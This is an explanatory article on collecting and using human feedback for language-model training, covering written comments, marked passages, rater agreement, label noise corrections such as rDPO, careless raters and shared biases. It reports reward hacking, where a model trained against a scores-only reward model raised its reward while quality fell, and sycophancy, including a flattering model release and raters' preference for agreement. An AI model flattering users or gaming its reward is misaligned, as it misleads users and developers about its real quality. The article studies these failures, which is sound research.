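Of the three versions of Meta's model, the aggressive one earned the most hearts but had the lowest helpfulness score, which shows that optimizing a useful measure can make a model worse. Using clicks to choose which version to release also favors behavior that attracts clicks, though less strongly than training does, and OpenAI's trial shows that this can lead to the release of a bad version. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to block releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

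Thumbs down are more useful for finding individual failures. OpenAI says they usually mean that something went wrong, and a developer who only needs to choose which conversations to inspect can tolerate some false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that picks out AI agents' sessions for inspection. If there is a thumbs down, a failed tool or an abrupt exit, the system immediately analyzes what caused the problem. Less direct signs, such as rephrasing, must first pass a confidence threshold. The system uses only the strongest sign, so several weak ones don't add up to an alarm.

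Developers who rely on complaints find only the failures that users notice and dislike. Raters also have to read conversations that nobody complained about to find failures such as a false booking confirmation or an error that flatters the user.

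## When is written feedback worth its price?

Written feedback takes a rater longer than a verdict does. How much longer depends largely on how closely the rater already had to read to reach a verdict.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) timed 32 professional raters as they compared pairs of chatbot replies, with "neutral" as a third option. A verdict took about 57 seconds on average. The raters then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 275 seconds for helpfulness judgments and 309 for harmlessness judgments, about five times as long as the verdict.

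The extra time was far smaller in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, where raters read two long answers and their source document. Comparing the answers took 419 seconds, and also marking liked and disliked passages raised the total to 455 seconds, an increase of 9%.

These raters had already read both answers closely to compare them, so the marks mostly recorded thoughts they'd had while reading. They also ticked reasons from a list, which is quicker than talking. The raters in He and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to go back over a short task they had finished and describe how they had understood the conversation, judged each reply and made their choice. Even so, 36 seconds seems too little time to mark passages and tick reasons when an average pair had about ten passages and forty reasons. Marking passages while reading probably saved these raters some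 deliberation at the end.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), raters took about six minutes per question either to compare four answers or to mark the errors in one, so marking took about four times as long per answer. Writing a good answer from scratch took 15 minutes.

A developer can use these times to compare kinds of feedback. For short chatbot replies, one spoken explanation takes as long as five more verdicts, so it is worth collecting only if the model learns more from it than from those five. For long documents, marking a pair takes less than a tenth as long as making another comparison.

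Results from He and colleagues suggest that written explanations can be worth their price once more verdicts have stopped helping. The researchers gave language models up to eight of a rater's past verdicts and asked the models to predict that rater's other verdicts. Including the rater's explanations raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness. These gains are small, but going from four examples to eight added almost nothing.

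### Rewriting the answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, turned comments into training examples in four steps:

1. A model writes an answer, and a person comments on it.
2. A model receives the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several new versions.
3. A scoring method picks the version that seems to follow the comment best.
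4. The developer trains the model to produce that version from the prompt alone.

The last step leaves out the comment, so the model has to learn to avoid the fault without the hint.

Researchers wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train GPT-3. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to those by the posts' authors 51% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model trained on the uncorrected first drafts 44% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so chance could explain the difference.

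In a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired raters to comment on 5,000 summaries, naming the most important fault in each. The model trained with these comments beat new human-written summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 27.3% after training on first drafts and 28.9% after training on human-written summaries. These win rates are lower than in 2022 partly because the new human summaries were much better than the Reddit ones.

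The researchers also checked how much of the improvement in the rewrites came from the comments:

| Summary | Preferred to the first draft | Fixed the main fault named in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without the comment | 59% | 31% |
| Rewritten with the comment | 64% | 50% |
| Best of five rewrites with the comment | 69% | 57% |

Asking the model to try again without a comment produced about two thirds of the improvement from a single rewrite with one. A developer who compares rewrites only with first drafts will therefore overestimate how much the comments help.

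The same raters had also compared pairs of summaries. Using a reward model trained on those comparisons to pick the best of 64 drafts beat every model trained on rewrites, although generating 64 drafts for each answer takes a lot of computation. Combining the two methods did best, with a win rate of 50.8% against human summaries, but this figure comes from a separate evaluation. The result suggests that the models learned partly different things from comments and comparisons.

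### Turning marked passages into pairs

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* turns rewrites into training pairs. A small Llama model received its own answer with one rater's marks and rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each new version formed a pair with the one before it, and the newer version counted as the preferred answer. Raters disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so the rewrites of two answers gave about 9.4 pairs. The rater's own comparison of the two answers added one more, for about 10 pairs instead of 1.

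Human judges compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores:

| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | 1377 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| Pairs of original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Pairs of successive versions | 1634 |

Training the model to imitate the rewrites, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done, didn't help. The rewrites became useful once the model could contrast them with the passages they replaced. This method led ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which means its model would win about 73% of the time. The lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points, but the method took only 9% more rater time.

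The number of pairs mattered much less. The model scored 1620 with 277 of the 1,303 successive pairs, and the difference from 1634 is well within chance. As with pairs split from a ranking, ten pairs made from one answer are worth much less than ten independent comparisons. Pairs made from one answer can also be harder to train on. DPO sometimes broke down on pairs that differed by a single edit, and the researchers used a different loss.

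### A separate reward for each kind of error

Marked passages can also train reward models that judge parts of an answer. Wu and colleagues had raters mark three kinds of error in answers to factual questions, then trained a reward model for each kind. One model checked each clause for irrelevant or repetitive text, another checked each sentence for false or unverifiable statements, and the third checked the whole answer for missing information.

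During training, the language model received each reward at the end of the clause or sentence it applied to. The reward was +1 if the reward model found no error and −1 if it did, multiplied by 0.3 for relevance or 0.5 for factual accuracy. A relevant but false one-clause sentence would therefore receive 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With a single reward for the whole answer, the language model would need many answers to learn which sentence had caused the reward.

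Showing a model where its faults are helps even when the feedback adds no other information. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity detector as the judge. One version received a single score for the whole text. The other received a score after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence minus its toxicity after it. These scores add up to the whole-text score apart from a constant, so both versions were trained to maximise the same total. The version with sentence scores reached a toxicity of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the other, and wrote more fluently.

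On the factual questions, Wu and colleagues tested their method against training on preference comparisons that took raters the same time per question. The reward model for missing information ordered 70.9% of test pairs correctly, while the one trained on overall preferences ordered 57.2% correctly. Learning which answer leaves out more seems easier than learning which is better overall. People then judged 200 pairs of answers from the two resulting language models. The model trained on marked errors gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of pairs and the less complete one in 9.5%, and the rest were tied. Its answer was better overall in 30.5% of pairs and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

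Separate rewards also require the developer to decide how much each kind of error matters, and the raters' marks don't show which balance users would want. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer. They were more complete and more accurate, but less relevant. Without any relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the source text.

A comment can also state a general rule, which may teach a model more than a score for one answer. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025). When the feedback contained no errors, descriptions that gave one score to a group of similar situations generally produced the best results. But the simulation calculated each score by averaging the true rewards in the group, and no human rater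 could be that precise.

### Training a critic

A reward model can also learn to write its own comments. It reads two answers, describes their strengths and weaknesses, and picks a winner. Developers usually reward it for picking the same winner as the human raters, whatever reasons it gives.

Checking only a critic's verdict lets bad reasoning through, because a critic that guesses between two responses will be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' comments with those of human raters in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. Flawed comments accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of these comments were false, and others were true but focused on trivial points and missed the main fault. An AI model compared the comments, and it agreed with hand labels in 45 of 49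 test cases.

Wang and colleagues then trained critics with a reward that also depended on the comment:

- A wrong verdict earns 0.
- A correct verdict earns 1.
- A correct verdict earns a bonus if the critic's main points sufficiently match the human rater's.

With the bonus, a small critic's average accuracy on seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The effect was larger on a language model trained against the critic. In AI-judged matches against a model trained with a verdict-only critic, that model won 52% and lost 39%, while writing shorter answers.

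Human comments are scarce, so most comparisons come without them. Giving the bonus only where comments existed did worse than ignoring the comments, probably because the critic was then rewarded for different behaviour on the two sets of data. Wang and colleagues solved this by training another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without comments, and updating that model as the critic's writing changed.

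Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of each comment's content. From 12,000 human comments, they trained a model to list the points that a good critique of two particular answers should make. A second model marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If the numbers of these are m, u and e, the critique's score is:

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The researchers then applied these lists to another 48,000 comparisons without comments. The resulting critics beat those from Wang and colleagues' method on all seven tests.

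Comments may also make a reward model harder to exploit. In Ye and Benton's *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a small model learned to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each story and then a score. One reward model learned to reproduce the full assessments, and another learned only the scores from the same number of stories. When the story writer was trained to maximise the scores-only model's rewards, that model failed within 200 training steps after every update, meaning that its rewards kept rising while the expert's opinion of the stories fell. The reward model trained on full assessments was much more resistant to this failure. When it was updated regularly, the story writer trained with it reached the same level as one trained directly on the expert's scores, but needed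 only a third as many expert assessments.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments, however, because the first reward model wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the second gave a score directly. That difference alone could have made the first more robust. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. A human expert would also be less consistent than a language model and far slower, which matters because even the cheaper method needed 20,000 assessments to start with. A lighter version needed 3,000 and achieved about 80% of the improvement.

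### Verdicts on single steps

In mathematics, raters can show where an answer went wrong without writing anything. PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels that mark individual steps of model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral.

With step labels, the rater judges each step of a solution instead of giving one verdict on the whole. The rater has to follow the steps in order either way, so each label adds little reading time. In a ten-step solution, the first wrong step could be any of the ten, or there could be none. Identifying which of these eleven outcomes is true provides up to 3.5 bits of information, compared with one bit for a verdict on the whole solution. In OpenAI's tests, a reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution to 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained only on whether final answers were correct.

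Developers have since found ways to avoid most of this labelling. Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight attempts succeed from step four and none succeed from step five, step five is probably wrong. This uses computing time instead of rater time, but it works only when the final answer is known.

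Much current training rewards correct final answers and uses no step labels. Wang and colleagues' results help explain why this works. They checked solutions to 500 mathematics problems and found that correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning, because it is hard to reach the right number by luck. True-or-false questions are easy to guess, so developers often remove or rewrite them. Essays and advice have no final answer to check, so the case for comments and marked passages is strongest for them.

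### Where written feedback goes wrong

Comments vary in quality more than clicks do. Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 model, trained with 100 comments the researchers wrote themselves, beat an existing model that had been tuned to follow instructions. The 2023 version did worse than that existing model when trained with 100 comments from hired raters. The researchers suspect their own comments were more useful because they often spelled out what the summary should include. A developer who tests the method on its inventors' comments may therefore overestimate how well it will work with comments from hired raters.

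Even a clear comment may not match what its writer wants. In the 2023 study, the raters who named each summary's main fault also wrote an ideal summary of the same post. Other people judged that only 74% of these ideal summaries dealt with the fault. Either the raters didn't always follow their own advice, or the judges couldn't reliably tell whether a summary had followed it.

Models can also apply comments incorrectly. In 2022, when asked to remove a few specified words from a sentence and change nothing else, GPT-3 succeeded only 38% of the time, and versions with under seven billion parameters succeeded less than 10% of the time. By 2025, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model could carry out the rewrites for the study of marked passages, though the researchers had to discard and regenerate those that changed too much at once. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey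 of learning from comments, identifies the opposite risk, that models trained with the full comment in view may follow every comment, including wrong ones.

Raters may also invent reasons after choosing. Someone who prefers an answer for its confident tone may say they chose it for its accuracy, and a critic trained to match that explanation learns a false account of the preference. He and colleagues acknowledge that their raters' explanations may partly be rationalisations, even with a replay to help them remember. Asking raters to mark passages before they choose, as the study of marked passages did, should reduce the problem. To test a stated reason, a developer can fix only the fault that the rater named and ask someone else to compare the answers again. If the preference doesn't change, the stated reason was probably not the main one.

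Developers often pay for written comments and then lose the detail by reducing them to scores or comparisons. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes this as a common mismatch between how developers collect feedback and how they use it. Li and colleagues' method shows why the lost detail can matter. If every critique that a model writes for an example leads to the wrong verdict, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from that example. Given a list of the points it missed, the model can try again and learn from a successful second attempt.

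Simplifying comments to some degree is still useful, because they are hard to combine. A developer can take the majority verdict of five raters, but their comments may name five different faults. Raters in the study of marked passages almost never agreed on the exact passages or reasons. Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on the exact start and end of an error, but reasonably high agreement on whether a given sentence contained a false statement. They trained on the sentence labels, so they kept the rough location of each error and could check one rater against another.

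## How much does random rater error matter?

Two raters comparing the same pair of answers usually agree 60% to 80% of the time. The figures below come from InstructGPT, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and three newer projects. *TaP* (2025) is a method for generating preference data automatically, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on professional work, and *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks.

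| Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's main raters | Answers to customers' requests | 73% |
| InstructGPT's test raters | Answers to customers' requests | 77% |
| Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers | Chat replies | about 63% |
| Raters for *TaP* | 300 pairs of answers | almost 80% |
| Experts for *GDPval* | Work products from their own occupation | 71% |
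| Raters for *MKA* | Whether a piece of work meets one criterion | 99.8% |

InstructGPT's main raters had passed a screening test, but Ouyang and colleagues found that a separate group of unscreened raters agreed with each other slightly more often. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on the average comparison and still disagreed 29% of the time. Expertise and time alone therefore don't guarantee that raters will agree on which piece of work is better.

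Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. MKA's raters gave pass/fail verdicts on single criteria and were unanimous on 99.7% of them. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each rater picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 73% of the time, each rater is right 84% of the time, so the error rate is 16%, well below the 27% disagreement rate.

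Without independence, the calculation fails. Two raters who both choose the longer answer agree every time, however often the longer answer is wrong.

Agreement can also be high because nearly every item gets the same verdict. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one check, two raters reviewed test material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they know about a user's preferences, and agreed 97.75% of the time. Both accepted almost everything, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was about −0.01. The high agreement is no evidence that the raters could identify items that should have been rejected.

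Asking the same person twice separates a rater's own inconsistency from differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They chose the same side 68% of the time. If each choice departs at random from the person's usual preference, this implies a 20% error rate. The true rate could easily be several points higher or lower, because the sample is small and a participant who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Still, 20% is a realistic rate to use when estimating the effects of random error.

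### What happens when 20% of labels flip

Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A, and random mistakes then reverse one label in five. The share of labels favouring A falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Most labels still favour A, but the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. In general, if p is the true share and ε the chance of a flip, the observed share is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

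| True preference for A | Preference after 20% flips | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 2.8 times |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 5.9 times |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 46 times |

The last column gives the factor by which flips increase the number of labels needed to identify the better answer with the same confidence. For close pairs, the factor is about 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.8 at 20% flips. It is much larger for lopsided pairs, but these need few labels to begin with. For example, putting a 90% preference two standard errors from an even split takes two or three labels with no flips and about 13 with 20% flips.

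Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels doesn't change which responses get higher rewards, but it shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. If 20% of labels flip, the fitted gap between two responses can't exceed 1.39, even when everyone prefers the same one. A developer could compensate for the shrinkage of small gaps by reducing β by 40%, which makes training follow the reward more closely. The largest gaps would still be far too small, so a dangerous error that everyone would reject could score only moderately worse than a clumsy sentence.

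This reasoning assumes that errors don't lean in one direction. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption for graded comparisons and illustrate it with an early twentieth-century contest to guess an ox's weight. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If most people had mistaken a thick coat for muscle, the average would have been too high.

### When errors depend on the item

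Errors often cluster on difficult items. Suppose the worse answer contains a subtle mistake in a quarter of pairs, and raters flip 60% of labels on those pairs and 7% on the rest. The overall flip rate is still about 20%. But on the pairs with subtle mistakes, a true preference of 90% for the better answer appears as 42%, so the reward model learns to favour the answer with the mistake.

Rater errors can distort the reward without reversing any preference. Suppose raters would prefer the better answer 90% of the time without errors, but flip 5% of labels on easy pairs and 40% on hard ones. The fitted reward gap is then 1.82 for the easy pairs and 0.32 for the hard ones, so training penalizes easily seen faults more than five times as heavily as equally serious faults that are hard to see.

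Random errors cancel out less reliably in small datasets. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a majority of five raters will pick B about 1% of the time. If each rater also has a 20% chance of recording the opposite of their preference, this rises to about 11%. The same problem occurs in large datasets when a topic or type of mistake appears in only a few pairs.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

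Researchers can measure the effect of random rater error by adding errors to preference data and training a model on it. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. A smaller model wrote eight summaries or chat replies for each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They mislabelled a chosen share of the pairs, trained the smaller model on the data with DPO, and counted how often the large reward model scored the smaller model's new answers above its old ones.

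When the error rate was below 30%, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a 45% error rate but did harm at 50%. The factor for close pairs fits this pattern. At a 10% flip rate, 100,000 labels contain as much information as 64,000 correct ones. The equivalent number of correct labels falls to 36,000 at a 20% flip rate, 16,000 at 30%, and 4,000 at 40%.

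In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) cite the 30-point loss as a general warning, but it applies only when nearly half the labels are wrong. Their own experiments give better grounds for concern. The researchers chose which labels to flip based on particular features, which could include answer length, rather than at random. With 10% of labels flipped, a small DPO model's win rate against its starting version fell from 67% to 60% on one dataset and from 87% to 34% on another.

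On the second dataset, the model still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly, although the answers it wrote were worse than before training. Measuring only ranking accuracy would have missed most of the damage. Xu and colleagues suggest that this dataset is more vulnerable because its preferred and rejected answers come from clearly different sources.

Gao and colleagues also tested remedies for labelling errors. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally didn't help. Training only on pairs with a clear difference in quality helped when mistakes were more common on close pairs, but not when every pair was equally likely to be mislabelled. In the first case it helped even though the best setting discarded over half the data. They measured the differences with the same reward model that determined the correct labels. Developers have no such model, so filtering would probably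 work less well in practice.

### A loss that corrects for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, the training penalty can allow for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a version called rDPO. For a flip rate of ε, the penalty is:

((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded label − ε × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 0.2, this penalty is 1.33 times the ordinary penalty minus 0.33 times the penalty the opposite label would have received. The penalties for the wrong order cancel when averaged over correct and flipped labels, which leaves the penalty that clean data would have given.

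The correction removes the distortion but doesn't recover the lost information. At ε = 0.4 the two multipliers are 3 and 2, so individual mistakes can change the model a lot. At 0.5 the labels are pure noise, and the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that flip rates of 5% to 20% cover most real data, but a developer has to estimate the rate for each dataset.

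In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested several corrections on about 20,000 comparisons, some of whose labels were flipped at random. Each figure below is a win rate, judged by a reward model, against ordinary DPO trained without added flips.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
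| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

rDPO recovered part of the loss. It is less dependable when the errors aren't random. In Xu and colleagues' tests of the small model, it had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO at every flip rate on one dataset and a higher one at every flip rate on the other.

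The last two methods adjust each comparison separately. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO reduces the weight of a label when the model's preference strongly contradicts it, and can reverse the label. PLC-DPO, an earlier method, mixes each label with its opposite in proportions that depend on the model's preference.

Neither method is good at finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of them, and at least half its flags were on labels the researchers hadn't flipped. PLC-DPO was no better than chance at choosing which labels to correct, yet it performed just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers flipped no labels. Much of their benefit probably comes from making training less confident in every label, although the original dataset may also have contained mistakes.

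Rater errors are hard to detect from a single label. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, even someone who knew the true reward gap d would misjudge whether a label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 25% for a gap of 1.1. When the gap is small, an unexpected choice could be a mistake or a minority view.

### Disagreement without error

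Correcting for rater error does harm when raters disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose three in four people really prefer A, and a developer assumes a 20% flip rate. The developer would treat most of the minority's answers as mistakes and infer that 92% prefer A, raising the reward gap from 1.1 to 2.4.

Whether a rater's dissent is an error also depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who provide evidence and raters who have their own authority. If raters stand in for the designers, departing from the designers' view is an error. In early work described by Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their paid raters only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Anthropic's 2022 project instead let crowdworkers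 decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not select them for agreement, so some disagreement with the researchers was to be expected.

Raters sometimes give a verdict without having a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They propose repeating items later, rewording them and changing their order, because a rater with a stable preference should give the same answer each time.

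In one study, removing the least consistent raters from existing data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any raters would change some close majorities by chance. But the inconsistent raters' verdicts also leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more verdicts from them would not have cancelled the effect.

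Consistency checks don't detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently for months. Clearer instructions can resolve this kind of disagreement, but not one caused by different values.

### Averaging people with different aims

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's aims. They proved that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives.

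If every pair of answers is compared equally often, the rewards that best fit the Bradley–Terry formula make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The answer with the most wins therefore gets the highest reward, regardless of which raters preferred it.

This can favour an answer that few people want most. Suppose users ask about a medicine. Answer A gives full clinical detail, B gives brief reassurance, and C gives some of each:

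- 48% of raters prefer A, then C, then B.
- 48% prefer B, then C, then A.
- 4% prefer C and split evenly between A and B.

C gets the highest reward because it beats each of the others 52% of the time, even though only 4% of raters want it most. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution more than doubles the odds of C relative to either alternative. C may be a reasonable compromise, but asking users how much detail they want would serve almost everyone better.

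The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in a direct vote, but adding C gives B the higher reward, even though nobody ranks C first. Everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. When the range is wide, the developer knows that the average may hide a conflict, but not whose preference should win.

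### Careless raters

Raters also make avoidable mistakes. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding and "straightlining", which means choosing the same option every time. The developer's procedure can determine how much harm these do. A rater who always picks the first answer adds random error if the software shows answers in random order, but gives the newer model a false advantage if its answer always comes first. Shuffling the items keeps tired raters' errors from all falling on the same topic.

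Careless work can affect a substantial share of a dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. At least two more people reviewed each rating in *HelpSteer2* (2024), alongside automated checks, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71. Agreement is harder to interpret after filtering. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, but they calculated it after removing outlying verdicts.

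Developers commonly use three kinds of check:

- **Known-answer items.** The developer mixes in items that already have a reliable verdict. With 20 two-way items and a pass mark of 15, a rater who guesses passes 2% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time fails 1% of the time. Easy items catch guessing but don't show whether a rater can judge difficult answers.
- **Repeated items.** The developer shows the same pair again later. Swapping the two answers also exposes raters who always pick the same side.
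- **Estimates of each rater's accuracy.** The developer compares each rater with others who judged the same items, which requires no known answers.

Dawid and Skene developed the classic method for the third check in 1979 for errors in patient records. It starts with a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority verdict, and estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the answers, giving accurate raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. If errors are independent and symmetrical, a rater who is right with probability a gets a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). One rater who is right 90% of the time then outweighs five who are right 60% of the time.

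The method needs raters to have many items in common, but few of HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters judged the same sets of items. The method also assumes that each item has one true answer, so it can rate someone with unusual taste as inaccurate. If most raters share a bias, it will overestimate their accuracy and give less weight to the few who are right.

Weighting may not help much with yes/no judgements when the aim is to learn how opinion divides. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, predicted one group's views on social questions from a smaller group's answers. For yes/no answers, a trained model did little better than a simple average pulled towards a prior estimate. On a five-point scale, the model matched the average with 44% fewer people. They suggest that averaging discards information from detailed answers but not from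 yes/no ones.

### Raters who use a chatbot

A rater can also paste the answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Wang and colleagues let HelpSteer3's raters search the internet but prohibited them from using language models, though the ban alone isn't evidence that raters complied. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West used keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. Their estimate may not apply to comparisons, which take less writing than summaries, and chatbots have changed a great deal since then.

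The usual checks are poor at detecting raters who submit a chatbot's verdicts as their own. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other over 90% of the time, more often than human raters did. Such a rater may therefore look unusually reliable, pass the known-answer items and repeat the same choices a week later. If five raters use the same chatbot, the developer pays for five human judgements but learns little more than one AI judgement would show.

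When raters let a language model judge for them, how much it matters depends on the task. In *TaP*, models matched human raters up to 90% of the time. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people judged answers to their own questions, a language model predicted even their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. Developers can look for verdicts that arrive faster than anyone could read the answers, for pasted text, and for raters who match one particular model much more often than their colleagues do. None of these signs is proof, since a careful rater may agree with the model.

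## How do biases that raters share shape the model?

Unlike random errors, biases that raters share don't cancel out as judgements accumulate. The best-documented shared biases favour answers that are long, confident or neatly formatted, or that agree with the user. Most of the measured effects are small, with raters choosing the favoured kind of answer in fewer than 60% of comparisons, but training on even a small preference can make the model give that kind of answer habitually.

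### Length, confidence and formatting

Raters tend to choose the longer of two answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on this and other biases. In one study it cites, by Findeis and colleagues, the rule "prefer the longer answer" matched 57.1% of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and 57.7% of human choices in another dataset, PRISM. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 57% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.28. These figures reflect both bias and good judgement, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

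Raters seem to favor a confident tone, though it is less clear by how much. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. Reward models similarly give the same answer a higher score when its stated confidence is higher, and they can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

RM-Bench, a test of reward models, shows how much formatting and length together can affect a reward model's choices. The top-ranked model chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when style favoured that answer and 74.7% when both answers had the same style. When style favoured the wrong answer, it was right 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

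A bias in a reward model doesn't prove that raters share it. Another audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues found that one reward model gave higher scores to text with triple spaces between words and to invented quotations from a named official. Raters probably never preferred triple spaces, so the model more likely learned an accidental pattern.

### Agreement with the user

The flattery in the GPT-4o update made raters' preference for agreement the best-known of these biases, but researchers had measured it earlier. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these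 features, and it was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

With the others held equal, each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

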